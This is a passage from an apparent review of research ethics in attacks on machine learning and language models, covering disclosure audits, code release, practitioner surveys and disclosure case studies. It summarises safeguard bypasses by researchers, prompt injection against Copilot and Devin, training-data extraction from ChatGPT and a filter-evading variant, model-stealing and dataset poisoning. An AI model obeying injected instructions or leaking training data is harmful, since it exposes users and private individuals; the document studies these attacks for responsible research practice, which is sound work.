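The evidence on disclosure of safeguard bypasses is better because Happe and Cito counted only the papers in which researchers had bypassed a safeguard. In nine papers, researchers deliberately got around a model's refusals so that their agent would work, and none reported telling the model's provider. In three more, researchers chose models for their weaker safeguards, so they had no bypass to report.

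Nine papers is still a small sample. Even if researchers had a 28% chance of reporting each bypass, about one in twenty sets of nine papers would contain no reports. Happe and Cito also don't say how many of the nine used open-weight models rather than models a provider could still change. The result is consistent with hardly anyone in the field reporting bypasses, but it doesn't rule out that a substantial minority do.

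Happe and Cito suspect that researchers see a bypass as a by-product of getting the experiment to run, not as a finding. They trace the habit to the two early papers that they started their citation search from, one of which they wrote. At least some researchers had thought to warn providers, since three other papers in the sample reported contacting them, though about dangerous abilities seen in the models rather than bypasses.

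### Public code, and code that works

Researchers made the code public for 21 (39%) of the 54 hacking-agent papers. For six (11%), they printed offensive prompts in the paper but did not publish the full source code. For four (7%), they withheld the code or restricted access to it, citing security. The remaining 23 papers (43%) did not mention whether the program was available.

Happe and Cito sometimes describe half of the papers as withholding their code or prompts. That half combines four papers that presented withholding as a safety decision with 23 that did not address the matter. Those 23 may have withheld code out of caution, because the program was untidy, or because an employer owned it, and some may have released it without saying so in the paper. Of the 31 papers that did address the matter, 21 (about two-thirds) had fully public code.

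The two audits that cover ethics also grade the release of attack code in opposite directions. Happe and Cito treat public code as a missing safeguard and restricted access as a mitigation. Lent and colleagues treat public code as part of good disclosure, because defenders have less time than criminals to rebuild an attack from its description. They therefore marked down the 36% of papers without usable code, including those that linked to an empty repository or a dead address. A team that publishes its attack code could gain credit in one audit and lose it in the other. Until people agree on whether to publish attack code, the release rate can't be used to measure responsibility.

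Apruzzese and colleagues found that the share of papers with public code rose from about 25% in 2019 (roughly six of 23) to about 65% in 2021 (roughly 27 of 41), though these samples are small. They accept that some authors had good reasons to withhold code, such as personal data or an employer's wish not to reveal how its system worked. They also suspect that some feared criticism if others found mistakes in their code. They don't discuss how many withheld code because criminals might use it.

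Public code may not be enough to reproduce a paper's results. Olszewski and colleagues found code for 298 of the 744 papers they examined and spent up to an hour setting up and debugging each one. They couldn't get 56% of it to run. They obtained results within 5% of the published ones for 59 papers, which is 20% of the papers with code and 8% of the whole sample. Some programs ran but produced different results, while others lacked files or settings, or didn't output the measurements reported in the paper.

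A link to code in an attack paper is therefore poor evidence of how much the release helped anyone. A broken program might be useless to a security team testing its own product, while a skilled attacker with more than an hour to spare might still get it working or learn enough from reading it. Olszewski and colleagues measured whether other scientists could check the results, not whether criminals could use the code.

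They also tested whether artifact evaluation committees, which check the code and data that authors submit with a paper, had made code available more often. They found no statistically significant change between papers from before 2020 and later ones (p = 0.068). But only one of the four conferences, USENIX Security, had such a committee during the period, so the comparison mixed its papers with many that no committee had seen. The result is therefore not strong evidence that the committees failed.

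In a follow-up, *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined 2,009 papers on all security topics at four other conferences. They found links to code or data in 579 (about 29%) and could run 35% of what they found. Fifty-six links were dead, more than half of them from the previous four years. An auditor who reads a paper soon after publication may therefore record code as public that later becomes unavailable.

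*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports on 1,892 research artifacts from the four leading security conferences between 2023 and 2025. More than a quarter of them (504) contained no source code, only other material such as data or documents, so counting every artifact as a code release would overstate how often code is shared. These artifacts come from every area of security, and the proportion for attacks on machine learning could be different.

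### "Not reported" and "not done"

All these audits of disclosure measure what authors chose to write down. A researcher may have emailed a company, received no reply and not thought it worth mentioning, or may have told the company after the final version went to the publisher. Sri Ramulu and colleagues, who also interviewed 24 security researchers, conclude that published ethics sections leave out much of the discussion authors may have had. Happe and Cito therefore describe a missing item as a gap in reporting and say they don't mean it as an accusation.

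Lent and colleagues go further and conclude that the norm of coordinated disclosure has not yet reached research on language security. The lack of any mention of disclosure in papers gives this some support. As they point out, disclosing a flaw brings prestige in computer security, so researchers who have done it have a reason to mention it. But if they are right that language researchers don't share this norm, those researchers have less reason to mention a disclosure, so its absence from their papers is weaker evidence that they made none.

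Authors can also report that they did not notify vendors. *ADVERSA* (2026) describes tests that bypassed the safeguards of commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It says vendors received no notice before publication because the general techniques were already widely known and the work had found no new technical vulnerability. It omits the exact prompts that succeeded. One could object that a company may not know a familiar technique still works on its current model, but the paper at least gives readers a reason they can examine.

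Lent and colleagues code disclosure only as "yes" or "no", so a paper that explained a decision not to disclose would be coded the same as one that never mentioned disclosure. Happe and Cito's scheme would also group it with the undisclosed bypasses. A reader of the totals couldn't tell whether researchers had forgotten about the vendor or had decided that a report would serve no purpose.

The same uncertainty affects the figures on code. Happe and Cito recorded what each paper said about release, whereas Olszewski and colleagues searched online for each paper's title and checked the authors' websites. In one case they found the code only through a Twitter thread. A similar search might find public code for some of the 23 hacking-agent papers that don't mention release.

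### What better data would need

A better audit of disclosure would identify the papers to which disclosure applies before calculating what proportion of researchers warned the vendor. For each attack, the auditor would record which product or model it affected, whether anyone could still change that product, and whether the technique was new. This would avoid counting an attack on a network built for the experiment the same as an attack on a company's chatbot.

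The auditor would also have to look beyond the paper. Researchers could say when they sent their report and to which organisation, and share any reply. Vendors could confirm whether the report arrived and whether they changed anything. Neither Lent and colleagues nor Happe and Cito did this. Replies would be incomplete, and people who had disclosed properly might be more likely to answer, so the auditor would also need to publish the response rate. Even partial replies would show how often researchers disclose something without mentioning it in the paper.

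An audit's results also depend on how consistently different readers classify the same paper. Olszewski and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, which measures agreement between two readers after allowing for chance, with 1 being perfect agreement. Happe and Cito explain how they settled disagreements but don't report a measure of agreement. Their categories require more judgement than searching for code does, because a reader has to decide whether advice to defenders is specific enough or whether a prompt amounts to a deliberate bypass.

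Audits of papers are hard to automate. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, counted ethics-related words in papers from the four leading security conferences since 2000. They tried to build a similar word list to identify attack research, but "attack" appeared in the headings of too many sections on too many subjects. They also warn that a rise in papers mentioning ethics may only reflect growth in areas that have always discussed it, such as research with human participants.

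Their count stops at 2024 because USENIX Security made a discussion of ethics compulsory in 2025, a change that will affect every later audit. The conference rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because they lacked the required section. Before then, authors discussed ethics if they wanted to, or sometimes because a reviewer asked. Since the change, including a section has mostly shown that the authors followed the rules. Some of the researchers Hantke's team interviewed expected people to use language models to write the sections.

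Most of the hacking-agent papers also date from before the 2026 conference rules, so they can serve as a baseline. Happe and Cito doubt that the gap between recognizing harms and mitigating them will close, because authors can satisfy most of the new requirements by describing who might be harmed. Sri Ramulu and colleagues read 1,154 papers from 2024 and recorded whether each mentions ethics and whether it mentions responsible or vulnerability disclosure. Those papers may be a better starting point for studying attacks on machine learning. Someone could pick out the ones that attack a machine learning product, write to their authors, and do the same for papers from after the rules changed.

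## What reasons do attack papers give, and do practitioners accept them?

Researchers usually justify an attack in a sentence or two of the abstract, introduction or ethics statement. Seven reasons recur: raising awareness, helping defenders prepare, measuring a model's worst-case performance, understanding how models work, holding companies to their claims, testing safety training, and giving more people the means to test security. A paper may give several. Showing that an attack works is rarely enough to establish any of them.

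### Seven reasons and what they depend on

In *XOXO*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) studied AI coding assistants, which automatically send a language model parts of a programmer's project, including code by other people. A contributor could make harmless-looking edits to shared code that led the assistant to suggest insecure code to a colleague. The researchers demonstrated this on GitHub Copilot, "highlighting critical security gaps in current AI coding tools". Raising awareness is a good reason if the people responsible for a product don't already know about the weakness and can act on it. That seems to have been true here, because the vendor addressed the problem after the researchers reported it.

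The same paper gives other reasons. Štorek and colleagues tested eight models and concluded that they had found "a limitation in current LLM architectures", a claim about how models work. Such a finding can be worthwhile even if no criminal is interested in the attack, but it should hold beyond the models tested and help explain why they fail. They also point out that the attack succeeded "despite the safety alignment mechanisms in modern LLMs". An attack is a fair test of safety training only if it produces something the training was meant to prevent.

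They also describe Copilot as having "extensive code security safeguards" and then show it suggesting insecure code. This comes close to holding a company to its claims, but the description is the researchers' own, not GitHub's. To hold a company to its claims properly, researchers need a definite promise from the company and an attack that breaks that promise, not a stricter version of it.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a paper on prompt injection, says its experiments are "intended to support systematic security evaluation rather than attacks against deployed systems". It admits that attackers could reuse its test cases. Helping defenders prepare is therefore a good reason for the work only if real attackers would try similar attacks, and if defenders will run the tests and benefit from them more than attackers do.

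The worst-case argument appears in a 2011 paper by Huang and colleagues, who wrote that "secure systems should make minimal assumptions about what can realistically be kept secret". In the same passage, they warned that assuming an attacker who knows everything may be too pessimistic. To measure the worst case, researchers must also allow everything a real attacker could do and find something close to the most damaging input.

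Some researchers publish attacks so that more people can learn to test systems. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, write that professionals are "unarmed with the necessary tools or knowledge" to test AI systems thoroughly. They built two practice challenges for students that involve poisoning training data. Wider access was also the benefit claimed most often in the hacking-agent papers that Happe and Cito audited. Wider access is a good reason to publish if most new users are defenders who lacked the means to test their systems, and if criminals gain little because they already have similar tools.

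### Would anyone attack a stop sign this way?

The best-known challenge to the security justification came from inside the field, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018). Ian Goodfellow, one of its co-authors, had also helped write the Szegedy paper that made adversarial examples popular. The 2018 paper criticised papers that proposed defences against small changes to images and justified them on security grounds. One such paper called these changes a "major security concern in real-world applications". The criticism also applies to attack papers that make the same assumptions and claims.

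Gilmer and colleagues found a common set of rules in more than fifty papers. The attacker receives a randomly chosen image x with the correct label y, and may add any change δ whose size, by some mathematical measure, stays below a limit ε. The attacker then looks for the permitted δ that maximizes the loss L(x + δ, y), which measures how wrong the model's answer is. Researchers report how often the model mislabels the altered images.

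Few real attackers have to make changes that no person could detect. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match wants to get past a copyright filter, but the viewers are on the attacker's side and will put up with an obvious border around the picture. A spammer can write a message from scratch, so it doesn't have to resemble an original. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would face this restriction and found no convincing example.

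In the usual stop sign scenario, an attacker subtly alters a sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that anyone who wants to cause a crash could knock the sign over or put a bag on it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow down in the wind, so designers already have to make the car safe when a sign is missing. The best-known experiment with physical signs used plainly visible alterations, so it was more realistic in this respect than many of the papers that cited it.

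They make a similar argument about other common examples. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras would do better to hide the number plate than to make software misread it, because a person may check the photograph. Someone trying to get past a guarded face recognition checkpoint would prefer a good disguise, which might fool both the guard and the computer, to patterned glasses that fool only the computer.

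This argument is strongest when the attacker wants any crash and doesn't mind being noticed. Someone soon spots a fallen sign and puts it back up, but a subtle alteration might last longer and be easier to deny. Gilmer and colleagues accept that attackers can benefit from subtlety but object to treating it as a strict requirement. They describe their own scenarios as sketches that don't reflect a full understanding of the systems involved.

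Their second objection is that the measurements miss other attacks. If a model makes any mistakes on ordinary images, an attacker can keep submitting unaltered images until one is misclassified. Many defences made this attack easier by making the model less accurate on ordinary images. Gilmer and colleagues also tested the strongest known defence for a standard collection of handwritten digits. When they ignored the size limit and altered only the background, leaving each digit readable, the model misclassified every image. Drawing a random line across the digit also caused a misclassification, typically within about six attempts.

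They concluded that researchers should either start from a realistic attacker, preferably one seen attacking a real system, or give a different reason for studying small changes.

### What practitioners said about the threat

Two years later, in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Microsoft researchers Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) asked 28 organisations how they protected their machine learning systems. At each organisation they sought the views of a developer who built models and someone responsible for security, although in some small companies one person did both jobs.

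All 28 organisations said the security of their AI systems mattered to their business, but most were busy with conventional threats. One security analyst named phishing emails and malware as the main danger and said of attacks on machine learning, "This looks futuristic". Only six organisations, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem.

The interviewers also asked which attack would hurt each organisation most. Ten answers were data poisoning, which the researchers thought might be because Microsoft's chatbot Tay was so well known, and six were model theft. Only two were adversarial examples. Nobody chose physical ones, such as altered road signs, and the researchers suggest this was because none of the organisations made cars or drones. The published counts add up to 29, although each organisation was supposed to choose only one attack, so they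 are best read as a rough ranking.

These interviews don't show an informed rejection of attack research, because only five of the 28 organisations said they had working knowledge of the subject. Most said they lacked the right tools and wanted guidance, although the paper gives the figure as both 25 of 28 and 22 of 25. Many security analysts wrongly assumed that the popular libraries for building models already protected them from such attacks, so raising awareness among them was a reasonable aim. They were least likely to need papers about attacks they didn't expect to face.

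Later studies found much the same attitude. Apruzzese and colleagues list four from 2021 and 2022, including one by Boenisch and colleagues in which many developers admitted they had never thought about securing their models. In another, by Grosse and colleagues, participants generally responded to the idea of countermeasures with "Why do so?". *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) recorded why practitioners judged a threat relevant or irrelevant. Some had never encountered it, held no sensitive data or thought another threat more likely, which are sensible reasons to set a threat aside. Others thought security was someone else's responsibility or had misunderstood the scenario.

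Practitioners who don't know the subject are poor judges of how exposed their systems are, so Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners factual questions, such as whether outsiders could query their model or change its training data. They compared the answers with what six well-studied attacks require. All six were possible against at least some of the systems, but attack papers often assumed that an attacker could alter more of the training data, or send more queries, than these companies allowed.

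This evidence is more useful than the interviews because it separates the attack from the paper's assumptions. A poisoning attack that needs a tenth of the training data does not threaten a company that lets outsiders supply only a hundredth, but another poisoning attack might need less. The researchers recruited volunteer respondents largely through social media and professional networks, so the proportions may not hold for industry as a whole.

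### When is a defence worth its cost?

Practitioners may also understand an attack and still decide not to defend against it. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, on adversarial examples. He asked "why prioritize this one?", pointing out that many other attacks were more common and already got past detection.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turned this into a calculation. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A, a fraction p of its inputs are attacks, and a model built to resist attacks loses z in accuracy. If every attack fools the ordinary model, and a mistake does the same harm whether or not an attacker caused it, the two models do equally well when z = A × p. A company whose model is 95% accurate, and which expects 1% of inputs to be attacks, should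 therefore accept a loss of no more than 0.95 percentage points. This limit doesn't account for the expense of training, which can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing for a resistant model.

Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies shouldn't build attack-resistant models, and that many could reduce the risk more cheaply by changing the system around the model. But this conclusion depends heavily on how much more damage an attack is assumed to do than an ordinary mistake. If it does a hundred times as much, then by the same equation a resistant model can lose almost 48 points of accuracy and still be worth building. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ this much, for example when a fraudster moves a loan abroad and the lender can't recover it. Their argument is persuasive for a shop's recommendation system, but much less so for a bank's fraud detector.

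### What phishers and contestants did

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for adversarial examples among real attacks by searching the AI Incident Database in August 2022, when it held more than 1,600 reports. The term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In 2020 the consultancy Gartner had predicted that 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples by 2022.

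They then examined a commercial product that detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages in July 2022. Of the pages imitating the 40 most frequent targets, it marked 9,174 as uncertain and sent them to human analysts. The researchers looked through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples.

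The criminals had apparently used simple methods. Many pages had blurred, cropped or restyled logos, and some left out the company's name. Phishers had used similar tricks for decades to defeat software that reads text in images. The researchers found no good reason to think that anyone had calculated the changes on any of the 100 pages from the gradients mentioned in their paper's title, which show how each small change to a model's input would affect its output.

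This sample is poorly suited to finding the most successful attacks, because the researchers examined only pages the detector was uncertain about, which excluded any it confidently judged safe. They also acknowledge that nobody can reliably tell from a finished page how it was made. The study shows that simple tricks were common and sometimes effective, but it doesn't rule out sophisticated attacks.

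Facebook's spam defences suggest why attackers might find attacks on image classifiers unattractive. The defences have four layers, which check first for automation, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for suspicious patterns of activity, and finally for forbidden content. The image classifiers that researchers often attack are mostly in the last layer. The first layer is likely to block an attack that sends thousands of test images in quick succession.

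In a 2021 competition, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page. Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries it sends, and by that measure the winning attack took the least. The winners sent 320 queries, while the third-placed team sent 608 and the fourth 9,982.

The winning attack probably did not take the least human time. The two winners finished on day 42, whereas the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. The winners spent some of that time waiting to see how their rivals did, so the difference in work was smaller than the difference in dates. The fourth team had probably automated its queries and may have done little work by hand. A criminal who pays nothing for queries might prefer that team's method. Attack papers that aim to help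 defenders prepare should therefore estimate the attacker's time and expertise as well as count queries.

### Must research imitate present criminals?

One complaint about attack papers is that real attackers rarely know a model's parameters. One reply is that security engineers should plan for an attacker who knows how the system works, because secrets leak. Apruzzese and colleagues agree that this is appropriate in research, but they think companies are right to deal with common threats first. The reply doesn't address Gilmer and colleagues' complaint that many papers give the attacker too little freedom. For example, a paper may assume the attacker has complete knowledge of the model but not allow them to crop a picture, so it doesn't measure the worst case.

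Another reply is that attacks improve. An attack that now takes an expert weeks may later become a program that anyone can run, and a company that waits until a criminal uses it will have no defence ready. There is some support for this in work by Song and Mittal, cited by Apruzzese and colleagues, on attacks that reveal whether someone's data was in a training set. Attackers with limited knowledge did almost as well as those with full knowledge, and the gap was much smaller than earlier researchers had estimated.

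Even so, an attack that has become easier may still be harder than the alternatives. Phishers have little reason to learn gradient-based attacks while blurring a logo is enough to evade detection. They would have more reason if defenders learned to catch blurred logos, so the likelihood of a sophisticated attack depends partly on how well companies deal with simple ones. Researchers who rely on this reply should explain what would make attackers switch to more sophisticated methods.

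The third reply is that basic research needn't resemble real attacks. Goodfellow added a note to the 2018 paper saying that work on small changes to inputs can be useful if it reveals something fundamental about deep networks, and that it may matter for security later. Gilmer and colleagues accept this and ask only that researchers state it as their reason. Szegedy and colleagues never claimed to study an attacker.

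The benefit to security has been slow to arrive. Goodfellow and two co-authors proposed small changes to inputs as a toy problem that would be easy to score, hoping that its solution would carry over to harder problems. By 2018 the best solutions trained networks directly for the score, and they didn't seem to help against other kinds of attack. This weakens the claim that a better score on the toy problem makes a product safer, though not the case for studying small changes to understand networks.

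### What language models changed

Attacks on language models rely on fewer unlikely assumptions. A prompt injection can be written in ordinary language, and the attacker only has to put it where a model will read it.

Researchers have now demonstrated such attacks on many products in use. *The Devil is in the Context* cites an August 2025 report by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who used prompt injection to make Devin, an AI coding agent, open its machine to connections from the internet. Štorek and colleagues' attack on Copilot dates from the same period. The Copilot attack also does better than the stop sign attack on Gilmer and colleagues' main test, whether the attacker has an easier option. A malicious contributor could try to add insecure code directly, but a colleague reviewing it might notice, so the attacker has a practical reason to make the edits look harmless.

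These were demonstrations by researchers, and there is less evidence about criminals. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Security Response Center considers prompt injection through outside material one of the most prevalent techniques in real incidents, but gives no number of incidents. Microsoft's security team also hears about weaknesses from researchers, so not everything it sees is a crime. Still, this ranking by a large vendor differs considerably from the eight search results in an incident database.

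Practitioners' advice has changed too. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection first in its 2025 list for applications built on language models. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) recommends that organisations restrict what AI tools can reach, require human approval before the tools run code, and include AI in penetration tests. Organisations can follow most of this advice without making the model more resistant to attack, which is close to what Raff and colleagues recommended.

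Recent surveys show widespread concern about AI security. SC Media's *Cybersecurity professionals cite agentic AI, LLMs, and cloud infrastructure breaches* (2026) reports that the security company Bitdefender surveyed more than 1,200 professionals, and about 45% named internal AI systems and language models as a primary concern. A similar share named cloud infrastructure. The Cloud Security Alliance's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* reports that 92% of security leaders worry about how AI agents affect security.

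Practitioners can worry about AI without worrying about the attacks in research papers. In Bitdefender's survey, the most common AI-related fear was that criminals would use AI to write malware that keeps changing, which is an attack using machine learning rather than an attack on it. The next was that sensitive data would leak into public chatbots, which can happen without an attack if an employee pastes in a document. Security companies also have an interest in reporting that their customers are worried. The questions differ too much from those asked in 2020 to calculate a trend.

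Organisations' practices may be better evidence. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey of more than 300 security professionals, who most often protected AI with general-purpose security tools they already had and least often with products made specifically for AI security. In a survey by the security company Check Point, summarised in TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls, report finds*, 56% of organisations had no formal process for testing the security of generative AI applications or tested them only occasionally.

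Kakkad and colleagues' survey, though published in February 2026, is weaker evidence about current opinion. Only 12 professionals took part, and the researchers recruited some of them at a 2023 conference. Respondents with a security background were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning, while a machine learning background made no statistically significant difference. This fits the earlier interviews, but with so few respondents, a couple of different answers could have changed the result.

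The newer evidence most clearly strengthens two of the seven reasons, raising awareness and helping defenders prepare, mainly in papers on prompt injection and attacks on agents. Vendors and security bodies now treat these attacks as present dangers, and organisations can take measures against them. The evidence gives little support to the reasons offered in papers about invisible changes to photographs. If anything, the success of attacks that use plain written instructions supports Apruzzese and colleagues' view that attackers will choose methods that take little effort.

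The shortage of testing in Check Point's survey gives some support to the case for widening access. It doesn't show that those organisations would use published attack tools, and a company without a testing process may need staff more than software. For safety training, outside researchers already supply much of the testing material. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) identified 107 datasets and code repositories for testing language models by attacking them. Academics alone produced 39, academics and companies together produced 34, and companies alone produced 19. Incidents are less relevant to whether an attack explains how models work or exposes a company's false claim, which depends on the quality of the experiment and on what the company promised.

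### Whose security?

All these arguments treat the system's owner as the one who deserves protection. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) question this in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, which was co-written by Siva Kumar, who led the Microsoft interviews. They point out that a person attacking a face recognition system may be a bank robber or a peaceful protester hiding from an authoritarian government, and that the system can't distinguish them. The US defence research agency DARPA had announced a programme to make machine learning "safe and incapable of being deceived", and Albert and colleagues asked who would be kept safe, and from whom.

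Some attack papers give examples of attacks that could help the people a system affects. Someone could test whether a company had used their photograph to train a face recognition model, and use the answer to decide whether to sue. A photographer could alter pictures of a demonstration so that software would be less likely to detect the faces. Where a lender keeps its model secret, extracting it may be one of the few ways to find out whether it discriminates by race or gender. A defence that blocks these attacks protects the lender or the surveillance company but leaves the people it judges or watches worse off.

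The critique doesn't show that attack research usually supports the wrong side. The same method can hide a protester or a robber, and most of the paper's cases are possible uses rather than actual ones. Its account of an escalating contest between protesters and a surveillance state is speculative, as the authors say. But it does identify a problem with publishing protective attacks. Once protesters can avoid recognition, the state can study their method and improve the system, or switch to recognising people by their walk.

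The critique also applies to the cost calculations, which leave out people whom a system wrongly identifies or refuses a loan. Raff and colleagues count losses to the company that runs the model, and Apruzzese and colleagues weigh costs to the attacker and the defender. "Helping defenders prepare" is therefore an incomplete reason until researchers say whom the defenders are protecting.

This makes it harder to decide whom to tell. If a researcher finds a way for protesters to avoid face recognition and privately warns the vendor, the vendor can block the method before any protester hears of it. Similar disagreements have arisen over tools that artists use to stop AI models from imitating their work. Albert and colleagues want vendors to refuse to strengthen systems for customers who would use them to violate human rights, and want security staff to ask how the products they protect will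 be used. They concede that such voluntary commitments have done little to stop governments from abusing commercial spyware.

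## What has happened when researchers warned the affected party first?

Although Lent and colleagues found that none of 80 papers on language security reported disclosing their findings to an affected party, researchers have described whom they warned about several well-known attacks and what happened next. In the best-documented cases, someone changed a product, a dataset or a tool after the warning. Most of these changes blocked the published attack or made it more expensive, but did not fully fix the underlying weakness.

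### One prompt blocked, then another

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that a certain kind of prompt could make ChatGPT reproduce text from its training data. The researchers first noticed ChatGPT behaving strangely in response to such prompts on 11 July 2023, while working on a different paper. According to their blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, they didn't understand what they had found until 31 July, when they matched ChatGPT's output against a public dataset. They sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later.

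The attack on ChatGPT recovered more than ten thousand passages for about $200 in queries. One answer contained a real email address and phone number, so the attack could expose people whose details were on the web, even if they had never used ChatGPT.

The embargo could not keep the odd behaviour itself secret. Several other people noticed it independently in early August, and at least one posted about it on Twitter, though they didn't realise that the text came from training data. Dropbox's security staff had also published research that summer on what now looks like a related effect.

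OpenAI responded with a filter that rejected prompts of the published form. How well the filter worked on the day the embargo ended is unclear. Breitenbach and Wood (2024) say in one passage of *Bye Bye Bye* that it was added before the paper's release and in another that it was added afterward. After publication, ChatGPT refused the request when 404 Media tried it (*Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*), but SFGATE reproduced the problem.

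In their blog post, Nasr's team distinguish an exploit, which is one way of attacking a system, from the vulnerability that makes it possible. The filter dealt with the exploit. The vulnerability was that ChatGPT had memorised a lot of its training text, and that some prompts could override the behaviour it had learned as a chatbot. The team warned that other exploits might look nothing like theirs.

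About six weeks later, in January 2024, Breitenbach and Wood of Dropbox, which uses OpenAI's models in its products, discovered that a variation on the original prompt got past the filter. It also worked on GPT-4, which the original paper had not covered. They reported this to OpenAI on 24 January. OpenAI asked for 90 days before publication, but it had widened its filter by 29 January and agreed to let Dropbox publish on 19 March.

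The usual 90-day software deadline doesn't fit either job well. Five days was enough to change the filter, but retraining a large model and checking that it has stopped memorising may take far longer than 90 days. By 2025 the original researchers had two attacks of this kind, which Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) used in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* to undo a model's chatbot training and recover thousands of training passages.

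A flaw in the ordinary web code around a chatbot can be easier to fix than one in the model itself. Willison (2026) describes a flaw in ChatGPT's pages for sharing conversations, where a malicious link could expose the private data of a signed-in user who opened it. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid a $5,000 reward. Its engineers could change the code that allowed the attack, whereas nobody could locate the part of ChatGPT that had memorised a stranger's phone number.

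Nasr and colleagues also sent drafts to the creators of the public models they had studied, including GPT-Neo, Falcon, Mistral and LLaMA, from which they had extracted training data with simpler methods. Because these models were open-weight, the warning could help their creators only with later versions. The researchers believed that their separate attack on ChatGPT didn't work on any other commercial model they had tested. Dropbox later concluded that its version of the attack also worked on other suppliers' models. Researchers' first list of affected companies may therefore be too short, even if they made an honest effort to check.

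### Several companies, one deadline

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024), many of the same researchers described a weakness that affected more than one company from the start. Outsiders could extract the final layer of certain commercial models, which also revealed the models' width. Companies often keep such details secret from competitors.

The idea behind *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) dates from 2020, according to the team's blog post of the same title. They saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised that it would work on the interfaces through which companies sell access to their models. They built a working version in November and warned the affected companies in December. Google changed its interface after the standard 90 days, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the paper came out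 later that month.

The team warned every service they knew to be vulnerable. They also warned several popular services that the attack didn't work on, in case a variant did. This precaution is sensible when companies build similar products, and it takes little effort, although each extra recipient increases the risk of a leak. Some companies had nothing to fix. Anthropic, for example, had never offered the setting that the attack relied on.

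The researchers got OpenAI's permission before running the attack on five of its models. For two older models, ada and babbage, they recovered the entire layer for less than $20 in total. For two versions of GPT-3.5, they recovered only the width, for $200 and $800, and estimated that the whole layer would have cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed that the widths were right and asked the researchers not to publish the GPT-3.5 figures. They agreed, and deleted the data they had extracted.

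Both companies responded by limiting queries that combined two particular settings, which made the attack more expensive but not impossible. Carlini and colleagues had found that the attack costs about ten times as much without that combination. If that ratio held for the cheaper GPT-3.5 model, the estimated cost of extracting its final layer would have risen from $2,000 to about $20,000. That might deter a student, but probably not a rival company.

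A company could have gone further by removing one of the settings altogether, or by redesigning its models so that their answers no longer revealed the width. But customers used the setting for legitimate purposes, such as controlling which words a model may produce, and the redesign would have made the model less efficient. OpenAI had no quick way to remove the cause in the case of ChatGPT's memorised text, whereas here the companies had at least one and chose a partial fix that affected their customers less.

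The embargo may have been reasonable, because little was at stake for anyone but the companies. It protected their trade secrets, and the researchers saw no immediate practical consequence of someone learning this one layer. Ordinary users gained nothing obvious from the embargo, and some customers could no longer use certain settings together.

Finlayson and colleagues found the same weakness at about the same time. This supports the team's argument that silence would not have kept it from attackers for long. It also shows the risk of waiting for several vendors, since an embargo has to last until the slowest vendor is ready, and anyone else who finds the flaw may publish sooner.

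### Ten datasets and a download tool

The party to warn about an attack isn't always a company with a product. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined how cheaply an attacker could poison ten image datasets made up of web links by taking over some of the linked pages. The researchers took their measurements in May and August 2022, and the paper appeared in February 2023.

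"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" calculates that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned pictures, for $60. Earlier research had found that share large enough for some kinds of data poisoning. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of the ten datasets the paper examined. Older datasets were more exposed because more of the domains they linked to had expired.

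The researchers told the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six followed their recommendation to publish cryptographic hashes, or fingerprints, of the original files. These only help if the software that downloads the images checks them. Someone else usually maintains that software, so the researchers wrote the changes to the most popular download tool themselves. They also warned Wikipedia about a related weakness in the copies of its articles that it regularly releases for reuse. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a copy made before then preserves it.

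This repair addresses the cause, at least for changes made after a maintainer records the fingerprints. But it also rejects harmless changes, such as when a website resizes a picture, so developers who use it lose some of their data. It cannot help someone who trained a model on an unchecked download, or users of the four datasets whose maintainers hadn't adopted it.

The developers who trained models on these lists and the customers who used those models had the most to lose. Anyone can download a public list, so no maintainer could have named them all. A private warning could reach only the maintainers, and everyone else had to learn of the danger from the paper. An embargo gave the maintainers time to prepare fingerprints, but developers went on downloading unchecked images in the meantime. The delay is easier to defend because the researchers looked for signs that anyone was already exploiting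 the weakness and found none.

### A fix for one coding assistant

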